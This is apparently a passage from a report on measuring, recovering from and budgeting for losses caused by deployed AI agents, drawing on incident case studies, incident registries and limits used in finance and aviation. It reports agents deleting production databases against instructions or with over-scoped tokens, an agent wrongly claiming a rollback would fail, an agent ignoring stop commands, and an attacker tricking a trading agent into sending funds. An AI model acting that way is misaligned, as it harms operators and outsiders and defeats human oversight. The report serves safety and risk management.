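Chance has a large effect on drawdown even without a market trend. In the Brownian model used earlier for the growth of drawdown, the standard deviation of the maximum drawdown is about 41% of its mean when the total has no tendency to rise or fall. A trader with no skill whose account typically moves by 1% a day has an expected maximum drawdown of about 9% over 50 trading days, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. If one such trader's account falls 7% from its peak and another's falls 12% in a different month, the difference is not evidence that the first trader is safer.

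Agents that trade on the same days face many of the same market movements, so the difference between their results is more informative than either result alone. The usual comparison is with a portfolio that buys and holds the same assets, as in Yerra and Allam's test of their agent.

One way to isolate the agent's contribution is to divide its account value by the passive portfolio's value each day and measure the drawdown of that ratio. Based on the returns of Yerra and Allam's agent and the passive portfolio, this ratio fell from 1 to 0.84 over the whole test, a drawdown of at least 16%. In the falling market of 2022 alone, it fell by 14%. Underperforming the passive portfolio in both periods is stronger evidence against the agent than the drawdown of its account.

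The ratio is also biased, because a missed gain lowers it just as a loss does. In the first period of the example above, the account with half its money in cash has a relative drawdown of 14%, all of it from the market's recovery, when the account was growing. A fairer comparison for a cautious agent is a passive portfolio with the same average share in cash. An agent that falls less than that portfolio must have chosen better assets, timed its trades better, or been lucky.

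Rerunning a model over the same dates shows how much its decisions vary, but doesn't test it in other market conditions. A test of 20 runs in one calm spring contains no crash, so its drawdowns don't indicate how the agent would behave in one. Historical prices offer many more periods, including crashes, but a language model may have memorised them from its training data. Fan and colleagues gave their simulated sales promotions fictional names for a similar reason, since a model could use memorised information about a famous shopping festival to set prices.

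Evaluators who need live data can start a new account at regular intervals and report each one separately. Twelve accounts, each trading in a different month, give twelve drawdowns from different conditions, whereas one account that trades all year gives one drawdown, from its worst stretch. The monthly accounts can't show a decline that lasts longer than a month, so an operator who plans to run the agent all year also needs a year-long account.

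## Damage and recovery in deployed agents

A simulated shop usually loses money over days or weeks, but many of the best-known losses from deployed agents happened in seconds. The operators then spent hours or days finding out whether the damage was permanent.

### Deletions and what came back

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but it deleted the app's live database. According to an interview article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the database contained executive contacts.

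The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin then recovered the data manually. LatestLY reproduces posts in which Lemkin says the rollback worked after all. The posts about the deletion and the recovery are both dated 18 July, so the data were probably missing for a day or two at most. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, but the report that the agent made a false statement about the rollback comes from Lemkin.

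Even a full recovery of the data can cause other losses. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback affects the entire development environment, including the user's edits. A graph of database records would return to 100% even if the rollback discarded a day of other work.

The records of a second case are more detailed. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses and uses Railway as its cloud host. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a routine task when it met a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains but that also allowed deletions, and used it to delete the volume, which held the live database and its backups. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

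| Time since the deletion began | State of the data | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| About 9 seconds | The live database and its backups are gone | The founder, in press reports |
| 10 minutes | PocketOS has alerted Railway's chief executive, and its newest recoverable backup is three months old | The founder |
| 30 hours | The length of the outage, during which rental firms lack their bookings | Press reports |
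| Two to three days | The data are back, apparently in full | The founder and the host |

The early rows rely heavily on a post by the founder, Jer Crane, which Readwise reproduces. The recovery is better established because both sides of the dispute agree on it. Railway wrote that the customer had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) includes Crane's confirmation of 27 April. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters such as a data centre failure.

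The estimated permanent loss therefore fell from three months of bookings to apparently none within a few days. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) quotes Crane as saying that three months of reservations were gone, and also reports that the company recovered its data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". An incident record based on the first news reports can overstate the permanent loss. A record that notes only the recovery can understate the total harm, because restoring the bookings doesn't compensate rental firms for the hours they spent without them.

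The outcome also depended on which command the agent happened to send. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's help forum, another customer asks for the same kind of rescue after losing a schema (a group of tables inside a database). The reply explains that this case is very different because Railway's snapshot protects against deletion of a whole volume. If the agent had emptied the tables and left the volume in place, PocketOS might have had only its three-month-old backup.

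Other operators recovered less. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. In autumn 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season and months of editing, which left the show unable to air. If the season has to be edited again, recovery will take closer to months than days. This case is less certain than the other two recoveries above because the article presents the deletion only as reported.

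### What incident counts can measure

Operators also want to know how often such incidents happen. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. It separates events that harmed someone from demonstrations that harm was possible.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
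|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The registry has 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of them (24%) involved actual harm. That percentage depends on how many vulnerability reports the registry contains, so it can't be read as the share of agent failures that cause harm. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with actual harm, and excluding them raises the share to 31%.

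The same problem prevents the registry from showing that autonomy makes harm more likely. Actual harm appears in 54% of records about fully autonomous systems and only 8% of those about assistants, but most of the assistant records are vulnerability reports. Among failures without an attacker, harm occurred in 13 of 16 fully autonomous cases and all four assistant cases.

To estimate a rate, an evaluator needs the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. If operators complete $N$ runs, each has a probability $p$ of a harmful failure, and a share $q$ of failures becomes public, the expected number of public incidents is

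$$K = N\,p\,q$$

The registry contains 82 failures in which an agent took the action and no attacker was involved. If those came from 10 million runs and one failure in ten became public, the rate was about one in 12,000 runs. If they came from a billion runs and half became public, it was about one in 6 million. The registry is consistent with both rates. If the count $K$ doubles next year, the cause could be worse agents, wider use or more press attention.

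Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases without an attacker, about twice as many as the registry's 92. Cyera and the employer of the registry's creators both sell security products, which gives them a commercial reason to look for such cases.

Counts are also a poor measure of how large the events were, because each event is one record in the registry whether it affected one person or thousands. Kumar and colleagues considered their information on financial loss and reversibility too sparse to analyse, so nobody can calculate a CVaR from the registry. The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a security benchmark, involved an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database during ordinary work.

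### Too late to stop, and impossible to undo

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines what people could do once something went wrong. It sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, with some incidents counted under more than one. In 242 incidents the system had high autonomy, meaning it took the lead and acted without a person involved in each step.

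In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. Fifty-four of these involved high autonomy, including the PocketOS deletion. In another, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records, and the export appeared in the log only after the data had left.

In 42 incidents, the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or get a meaningful remedy. Twenty of these involved high autonomy. For example, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear the cache of one project, and it deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

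Another agent removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing what a booking system would let it do. Its user asked it to reverse the change, but it could not restore the person's place. The stranger bore the loss, so it would not appear in the operator's accounts.

The other 653 incidents may include damage that nobody repaired. The researchers assigned a kind of failure only when the source reports supported it, and many reports end before anyone knows the outcome. They draw no conclusions from differences between the counts, because the counts reflect what became public.

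The incidents vary widely in size. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. An attacker tricked a trading agent into sending away cryptocurrency worth about $106,200. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, deleted and recreated an environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Some large losses have no market price, such as the folder of about 15 years of family photographs that disappeared when Claude Cowork cleaned up a user's desktop.

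### How well recovery tools work

Most coding agents come with some means of recovery. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public evidence that these tools work in real use. The study covers 50 systems, of which 12 are research prototypes and 38 are harnesses or runtimes, the software that runs a model as an agent and carries out its actions. For each harness or runtime, Hapuarachchi looked for a report by an identifiable user on each of eight recovery mechanisms and recorded the outcome.

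This produced 128 outcomes. The run recovered fully in 19, recovered partly in 54 and failed to recover in 45. The other 10 were unclear.

| Mechanism | Reports of real use | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a saved checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Logs that help someone diagnose and repair the run | 25 | 7 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Retries, sandboxes and validation checks | 39 | 3 |

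Tools designed to restore an earlier state performed worst. Of the 27 attempts to resume from a checkpoint, 13 failed and 13 recovered the run only partly. Some undo commands caused further losses. A user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command after a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted changes. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, a user's undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

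Human approval failed in nine of 22 reports. In one, a user of Google's Gemini CLI chose to always allow a type of action so that a stalled installation could continue. The agent then ran a command that deleted files throughout the user's home folders. Logs did not fail outright in any of the 22 reports, but they only help a person repair the damage.

The study is good evidence that recovery tools fail in practice, but an operator can't use its figures to estimate how often their own backup will fail. For 98 of the 128 outcomes, the only evidence from users is in GitHub issues, which people mostly file when something breaks, so successful undos may go unreported. AI agents also did the initial coding, and Hapuarachchi then checked every outcome against its evidence without a second human coder.

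Compensation means reversing effects that have already reached an outside system, for example by cancelling an order or refunding a payment. The study also found that three research prototypes had tested compensation, but none of the 38 harnesses and runtimes provided it for an agent's actions. Their rollback tools may restore a file on the user's computer, but they don't reverse an order that a supplier has already received.

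### When an agent carries on after an error

An agent often continues after an error without asking for help. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measures how often this causes harm in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for shopping, mail, payments and other tasks. Unlike the incident registries, AppWorld's records include the runs in which nothing went wrong.

AppWorld agents write short programs that may make several changes in turn. Suppose a program adds an item to a cart, creates an address and then fails while placing the order. The first two changes remain, but the agent sees an error, rewrites the program and runs it again, which may add the item a second time.

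Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 failures of this kind in 13,988 runs. In 70.6% of them, the agent's new program repeated changes made before the failure. The researchers then drew 200 episodes from a slightly larger list and replayed them, saving the state of the apps before the failed program, after it and at the end of the run. They used these snapshots to confirm that 145 programs had made real changes before failing, and could determine the outcome of 143.

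In 30 of the 143 confirmed partial failures, the agent went on to do something harmful. It duplicated an earlier action in 20 cases, destroyed existing data in four, and made a new wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product, in six. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that 24.6% of recoveries from confirmed partial failures cause harm, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. Across all runs, their figures imply roughly two harmful recoveries per 100.

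Agents almost never repaired the new damage. The whole sample, including episodes where the snapshots could not confirm the first changes, had 51 harmful continuations, and the damage remained at the end of 49 of them. An evaluator who checks only whether the agent kept working after an error would count many of these as successful recoveries.

A simple rule that looked for repeated calls caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harmful continuations, because it missed harmful actions that did not repeat an earlier call, such as a wrong first order. The researchers also gave each action an identifier so that the system could reject duplicates. In a pilot with 17 episodes, this did not measurably reduce harm, because the model gave the repeated action a new identifier.

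Half of the 200 episodes in the sample came from models released before 2025. The other 100 came from models released in 2025 and 2026, but 86 of those came from gpt-oss-20b. The sample therefore can't show how often current frontier models make these mistakes.

### Choosing how to recover

A better approach may be to stop the original task and plan the repair separately. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, define the aim as getting from a harmful state to a safe one in the way people would prefer. They collected 1,130 comparisons between written recovery plans. People tended to favour fast plans that dealt with the immediate problem, even if they were less thorough or did less to prevent a recurrence.

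The researchers used these comparisons to train a small model that scores recovery plans. Their system generates ten plans and carries out the one with the highest score. They tested it on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent has already caused harm, such as exposing personal data or misconfiguring a computer. An estimated 67% of the time, people preferred its recoveries to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone. A version that chose plans using written criteria won 61% of the time.

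These results show that choosing among several plans can improve a recovery, but not how much of the harm the recovery removes. A judge can prefer the better of two recoveries even if both leave most of the damage in place. The tests also begin after someone has detected the harm, and detection can take longer than repair. People often disagreed about which plan was better. Their agreement score was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. An operator may therefore need to decide in advance whether speed or completeness matters more.

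In one BackBench task, an agent has posted a file of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. The agent deletes the message, checks who still has access and posts the file in the right channel. This is a sensible repair, but anyone who has already read the file still knows what it said.

### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes classifying an action, before the agent takes it, by what someone could restore afterwards.

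| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent or its operator can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
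| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without a person's authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the party responsible can restore that state without outside help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

The class depends on the surrounding system as well as the action. Before April 2026, deleting a volume through Railway's API was at least R3, because a customer without its own copy needed Railway's help to get the data back. Railway has since changed the API so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours. The same command from the same model is now much closer to R1, although a customer could still suffer an outage before noticing the mistake.

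Restoring an earlier state can also destroy later work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's change in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the changes kept the later work. If both edits were on the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. A recovery report should therefore state whether any work done after the incident was lost, as well as whether the old data was restored.

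Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility classes for 536 tools that agents can use. They put 203 of these above R0, including 115 in R4. The labels are still uncertain, because when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 matched the draft and 67 moved to a higher class. The classes also don't measure how much an action matters. Sending a harmless message to the wrong person is in a higher class (R4) than a day-long outage that an engineer can fix (R3), so an operator also needs an estimate of the loss.

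### Reporting losses that never come back

A mean recovery time can be badly distorted because it leaves out permanent losses. Suppose an operator has ten incidents. It recovers from six after 1, 2, 5, 24, 48 and 48 hours, from one after 30 days, and never from the other three. The mean of the seven recoveries is 121 hours. If the operator had never recovered from the 30-day incident either, the mean would fall to 21 hours.

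The operator can instead report the share of incidents that had recovered by fixed times, with all ten in the denominator:

| Time since the loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 40% |
| 1 week | 60% |
| 90 days | 70% |
| Permanently lost | 30% |

If the 30-day recovery had failed, the 90-day figure would correctly fall to 60% and the permanent losses would rise to 40%. The median recovery time, here 48 hours, can also be used as long as at least half of the incidents recover.

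Counting incidents can still hide the largest loss. If an operator fully recovers nine losses of 100 and recovers nothing from a loss of 10,000, 90% of incidents have recovered but only 8% of the money. For losses with a common unit, the operator should also report the share of the total loss recovered by time $t$:

$$S(t) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i L_i(t)}{\sum_i L_i(0)}$$

Here $L_i(0)$ is the initial loss in incident $i$ and $L_i(t)$ is the loss remaining after time $t$. This formula also counts partial recoveries, which a yes-or-no measure can't do. Valuing the remaining loss is a separate problem, especially for leaks and lost personal files.

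Recent incidents need different treatment from permanent losses. An incident that happened a week ago can't yet count for or against recovery within 90 days. The simplest solution is to calculate the recovery rate for each time limit only from incidents at least that old. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics developed for such unfinished records, can also use the newer ones. A loss known to be permanent should stay in the denominator for every time limit.

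An operator should also record who judged a loss to be permanent, and when. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, and PocketOS's first estimate of its loss was far too high. For services, the report should give separate times for restarting the system and recovering the data, because a business can reopen with an empty database.

### What a drawdown curve shows of a deletion

Daily morning readings of the share of PocketOS's data available would have shown 100% on Friday, almost nothing on Saturday and 100% again early the next week. The maximum drawdown and recovery time calculated from these readings would be roughly right. But the readings would have given no warning, because the drawdown was zero until the agent sent its command. Daily readings could also miss a deletion like Replit's if the operator restored the data before the next reading.

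More frequent readings help only if the damage happens in stages. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reported, apparently on the word of a Reddit user, that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* gives the time as 103 seconds and calls the deletion alleged. At a steady pace, that is about 466 files a second. An alarm set to sound once 1% of the files were gone would go off after one second. An automatic stop that took another five seconds would limit the loss to about 6%, but if a person needed a minute to respond, the loss would be about 59%.

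Being able to stop an agent matters as much as detecting that something is wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a Meta alignment director who watched an OpenClaw agent delete emails from her inbox and ignore the stop commands she sent from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

Drawdown is more useful when an agent loses money through many small decisions. In another case, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers persuaded it to cut prices and give away stock until the business went broke. Its operator could have seen the balance falling and stepped in while some money was left.

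## How operators set loss limits in practice

An operator who wants to step in while some money is left has to decide in advance how much loss is too much. A loss budget is the total loss an operator will accept from an agent, or a group of agents, over a stated period. Software companies, trading firms, banks and aircraft manufacturers already work with limits on failure or loss, and operators of agents can adapt methods from all of them.

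### Error budgets

Companies that run online services often set a target for the share of requests that must succeed. The error budget is the share that may fail, so a target of 99.9% leaves a budget of 0.1%. For a service that is either fully working or fully down, that is about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days, the monthly figure in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*.

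*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out a model policy from Google for a mobile game. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, the policy allows an error budget of 1,000 failed requests. If more fail, the team halts all releases except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent bugs until the service is back within its target. This is sensible because changes cause roughly 70% of the outages. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget also requires a written investigation and an urgent fix, even if plenty of the budget remains.

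The software company GitLab publishes its error budget policy. *Engineering Error Budgets* sets an availability target of 99.95%, which allows about 20 minutes of downtime every 28 days, and gives each product team the same allowance regardless of size. A team that exceeds its budget must put reliability ahead of new features. After three consecutive months over budget, it may face further restrictions. Managers can grant temporary exceptions, and one team has a target of 99.79%, which allows about 85 minutes.

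Stopping work can also do harm. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up and almost inevitably cause a series of broken releases afterwards. In Google Cloud's example scenarios, engineers block releases when the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause.

### Why every failure counts the same

An error budget normally counts every failure equally. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends dividing the number of good events by the total number of events. This puts every service on the same scale from 0% to 100%, so the same software can calculate budgets and send alerts for all of them. Counting failures equally does little harm when a typical failure is a page that doesn't load and the user can try again.

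An error budget suits agents much less well because it counts every failure equally. An agent that takes 100,000 actions in four weeks with a 99.9% success target is allowed 100 failures. Deleting a customer database would use 1% of that budget, the same as misnaming a file.

Counting failures also favours fixing whatever causes the most errors on average. In one of Google's examples, a bad release causes 14,066 errors, or 13% of the four-week error budget. A failed database server takes 20 hours to restore and causes 72,000 errors, or 65%. The company has two or three bad releases a year but only one server failure in five years, so bad releases use about twice as much of the budget over time. Google concludes that improving releases is the better investment. This is right for a company that can survive either event, but a company whose main client would leave after a 20-hour outage should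 deal with the server first.

Separate budgets can correct for this. Google suggests different targets for different customers, such as 99.99% for premium users and 99.9% for free ones. The blog post *Agent Evals Need Incident Budgets, Not Just Accuracy* proposes dividing agents' failures by severity. Unauthorised actions that are irreversible or affect outsiders get a budget of effectively zero, reversible mistakes get a tight one, and harmless failures get a larger one. When a budget runs out, the operator pauses the rollout of new features. The post gives no numbers. In its plans, GitLab only raises the possibility of including its most severe incidents.

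A separate budget for severe failures limits them more strictly than a higher weight within a shared budget. If a deleted database counted as 50 ordinary failures, an agent allowed 100 failures could delete one and still have half its allowance left. With a separate budget of zero, the first deletion stops the agent, even if it has made no other mistakes. The operator should define the severity tiers before any incident, because a team that wants its agent to keep running has a reason to classify each failure as minor.

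### Stops and position limits in trading

A position limit restricts the size of a bet, so it applies before any money is lost. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, set such limits in *Position Limits for Derivatives*. According to DTN's *CFTC Finalizes New Limits* (2020), the rule raised the limit for speculators in corn, wheat and soybean futures near delivery from 600 contracts to 1,200. A standard corn contract covers 5,000 bushels, so a speculator who has bought up to the limit loses $600,000 if the price falls by ten cents. The regulator sets limits to protect the market rather than the speculator, but an operator could use the same method to limit how many orders an agent has open or how many records it can change at once.

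A drawdown stop acts on losses that have already happened. FTMO, which tests traders on simulated accounts, sets a floor at the highest end-of-day balance minus 10% of the starting capital. An account that starts at 100,000 has a floor of 90,000. If the account ends a day at 108,000, the floor rises to 98,000 and never comes down. The trader breaks the rule if the account's value, including open positions, drops below the floor at any moment.

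FTMO updates the peak only at midnight, so an account that climbs from 108,000 to 115,000 and then drops to 99,000 on the same day has not broken the rule, although it has fallen 14%. The permitted loss is also a fixed sum, so an account that has grown to 200,000 can lose only 5% of its peak before it reaches the floor.

Some firms reduce risk in stages. Hedgeweek's *Millennium posts rare monthly loss amid index rebalancing trades*, citing earlier reports, says the hedge fund Millennium can halve a team's buying power after a 5% loss and dismiss its managers after 7.5%, with exceptions. Once the team's positions are half as large, the market has to move twice as far against them to turn a 5% loss into a 7.5% loss. Like the cushion rule, this can fail if a loss comes all at once, since a 12% overnight loss passes both thresholds before anyone can act.

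US stock exchanges also have stops for the whole market. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the thresholds as one-day falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 share index. A fall that reaches either of the first two before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes. Trading then resumes whether or not anyone has found the cause. A fixed pause suits a panic, which may pass by itself, but not a faulty agent, which will repeat its mistake when the pause ends.

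### Capital for the worst 2.5%

Banks must also hold enough capital to survive losses that their stops don't prevent. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of an international standard for bank regulation, uses expected shortfall (CVaR) at the 97.5% level, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes. Banks calculate it every day over a base period of ten days, with longer periods of up to 120 days for assets that take longer to sell.

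Recent data from a calm market would make this figure too low. A bank therefore has to find the 12 months since at least 2007 that would have hurt its present portfolio most. Older data may not cover everything the bank now holds, so it calculates the stressed figure from a reduced set of prices and rates and then scales it up:

$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathrm{ES}_{\text{reduced, stress}} \times \max\left(\frac{\mathrm{ES}_{\text{full, current}}}{\mathrm{ES}_{\text{reduced, current}}},\; 1\right)$$

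Suppose the reduced set gives 40 million for the stressed year and 10 million for the current one, and the full set gives 12 million for the current one. The result is 40 × 12/10 = 48 million, four times the full set's current figure. An operator could likewise base an agent's CVaR on its worst quarter on record instead of its latest.

The standard also limits how far a bank can count on different risks to offset each other. The bank averages its overall expected shortfall with the sum of the separate shortfalls for each class of risk, such as interest rates or share prices. If the first is 60 million and the second 100 million, the bank uses 80 million. Operators who run several agents on one model have good reason to stay closer to the sum, because a single fault could affect every agent.

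When a risk has too little data for any such model, the bank has to propose a stress scenario. If its supervisor rejects the scenario, the bank must use the maximum possible loss. The same rule would make sense for an agent's rarest and most damaging actions, since a few hundred test runs can't establish how often they happen.

### Limits on the length of a disruption

UK financial regulators limit the harm from disruption mainly by limiting how long it lasts. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Operational resilience* (2026) defines an impact tolerance as the maximum tolerable disruption to an important service, measured in time and by any other relevant metric. Beyond that point, clients could suffer intolerable harm or the financial system could be at risk. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to complete the testing needed to stay within their tolerances.

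For example, the Bank of England states in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) that the financial system must be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in severe but plausible scenarios. The time available for repairs therefore depends on when the failure starts. If the payment day ends at 18:00, a failure at 10:00 leaves eight hours, while a failure at 17:00 leaves one hour.

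This approach assumes the disruption happens and asks whether the firm can recover in time, so nobody has to estimate how likely it is. That is useful for agents, because their rare failures are hard to count. But the firm still needs to test its recovery, and the FCA acknowledges that many firms would struggle to stay within tolerance after a severe cyber attack or a major outage at a supplier. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a 2026 exercise on the loss of a cloud provider, with findings due in summer 2027.

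IT departments use two similar limits. A recovery-time objective is the longest a system should stay down. A recovery-point objective is the most recent data, measured in time, that the organisation is prepared to lose, and it determines how often backups must run. If backups run every midnight, an agent that deletes a database just before then destroys almost a full day of records. PocketOS's 30-hour outage would have exceeded a 24-hour recovery-time objective, and the company could not have met a one-day recovery-point objective on its own.

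All these limits apply to one disruption at a time. Ten three-hour outages can each stay within a four-hour limit, so an operator also needs a limit on total outage time.

### Probability targets in aviation

Aircraft designers have to make a failure rarer the more harm it would do. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator for large aircraft, gives these targets for each type of failure:

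| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

An operator can't show by testing that an agent meets the last of these targets, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a disaster, or some 340,000 years of agent time.

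The FAA requires that no single failure in an aircraft be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This holds only if the failures are independent, and the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are. By that standard, an agent and a second agent that checks its work count as one system if both use the same model. PocketOS also fell short of that standard, because one command deleted both the live database and the backups stored beside it.

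The FAA calls its numbers guidelines and doesn't accept a calculation alone as proof. The agency also considers it currently infeasible to assign a probability to mistakes by crew or maintenance staff. An operator who relies on a person to catch an agent's errors has a similar problem, since that person's attention may fade after a thousand correct requests.

### Limits on AI agents

In *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues), Google describes how it controls the agents that repair its own computer systems. The agents' permissions depend on how dangerous the task is. An agent called AI Operator can make repairs by itself for minor incidents, but a person must approve each critical operation. Before any action, a separate control system assesses the risk, based partly on how much of the error budget is left, and sends the request to a person if the risk is too high. Other controls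 limit how fast an agent can act, and a "Red Button" lets engineers pause all agents at once.

These rules combine an average with hard limits. An agent earns more freedom through its success rate on past incidents that experts have checked, but that average reveals little about its worst mistakes. To guard against those, Google requires that no single tool be able to take down its systems, whoever uses it, which is similar to the FAA's rule about single failures. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give a figure for how much damage the agents may do in a month, so outsiders can't tell how much risk Google accepts.

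Many companies limit what they spend on AI. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a survey by the FinOps Foundation, an industry group for managing technology costs, in which 98% of practitioners said they manage AI spending, up from 31% two years earlier. But capping the bill for running an agent doesn't cap the harm it does. The PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds, so it can't have added much to the bill.

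For agents that make payments, an operator can require approval above a certain amount. This alone doesn't limit the total, because an agent that needs approval for payments over $500 can still make 200 wrong payments of $500 and lose $100,000. The operator also needs a cap on all payments in a given period. If the cap is $c$ per day and it takes up to $t$ days to notice a fault and stop the agent, the largest possible loss is

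$$L_{\max} = c \times t$$

A faulty agent with a loss cap of $5,000 a day can lose up to $10,000 if someone checks the accounts and stops it within two days, and up to $35,000 if that takes a week. Operators who check sooner can therefore set a higher daily cap for the same risk.

Insurance can cover some of the remaining loss, but its terms matter more than its coverage limit. Suppose a policy covers data leaks up to $500,000 after the operator pays the first $25,000. A $400,000 leak would eventually cost the operator $25,000, but if the insurer takes four months to pay, the operator has to cover the full $400,000 until then. If the policy excludes actions by unsupervised software, the operator bears the whole loss. An operator should count insurance towards its loss budget only if the policy clearly covers agents and pays out quickly enough.

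### A loss budget from start to finish

A hypothetical online retailer uses agents to order stock, pay suppliers and issue refunds. It has $900,000 in cash. Its bank will recall a loan if cash falls below $500,000, and ordinary seasonal swings can use up $150,000. The retailer can therefore absorb an unexpected loss of $250,000 in a quarter without counting on insurance. It keeps $150,000 of this for other risks, such as fraud and unpaid bills, and gives the agents a loss budget of $100,000, or 40% of the total.

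The retailer divides the budget into tiers and treats all losses with the same cause as one incident, so that 20 wrong payments from one fault don't count as 20 minor mistakes.

| Tier | Example | Most that one incident should cost | Budget for 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A refund to the wrong customer | $500 | $20,000 |
| Serious | Repeated payment of the same invoice | $10,000 | $30,000 |
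| Severe | The shop goes offline | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Intolerable | A leak of customer records, or loss of their last copy | No figure | None |

The retailer needs to justify its budgets for minor mistakes and serious incidents separately. The agents handle 60,000 orders a quarter and make a minor mistake in one of every 1,000, at an average cost of $200. The expected loss is $12,000, and the actual loss should be close to that because it is the sum of many small, separate losses. Serious incidents happen about once a quarter. If they are independent, the chance of more than three in a quarter is about 2%, so the retailer budgets $30,000, enough for three at the maximum cost of $10,000 each. The daily cap of $5,000 and the two-day check described above enforce that maximum.

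For the severe tier, the retailer sets a recovery-time objective of 24 hours. An outage costs $2,000 an hour, so a full day costs $48,000. The retailer couldn't justify this tier by testing the agent, which runs once a day. To show with 95% confidence that the agent has at most a 5% chance of causing a severe incident in 90 days, the retailer would need more than 5,200 clean runs, which would take 14 years. It can, however, practise restoring the shop and measure how long that takes.

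The last tier has no budget because such a loss could be more than the retailer can absorb. The agents don't have permission to export customer records, and a backup is kept in a separate account they can't access. If either control fails, all agents stop, even if no customer has been harmed yet.

The agents can stay within the budget and still not be worth running. In an ordinary quarter they lose $12,000 through minor mistakes and perhaps $6,000 through a serious one. If they save only $15,000 in wages, the retailer should switch them off, even though these losses use less than a fifth of the budget.

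The retailer pauses a group of agents when what remains in a tier is less than the largest loss they could cause before someone stops them. For the serious tier, that is $10,000. Losses count in full when they occur, and refunds count only once the money is back. One quarter might go like this:

| Week | Event | Used in the serious tier | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
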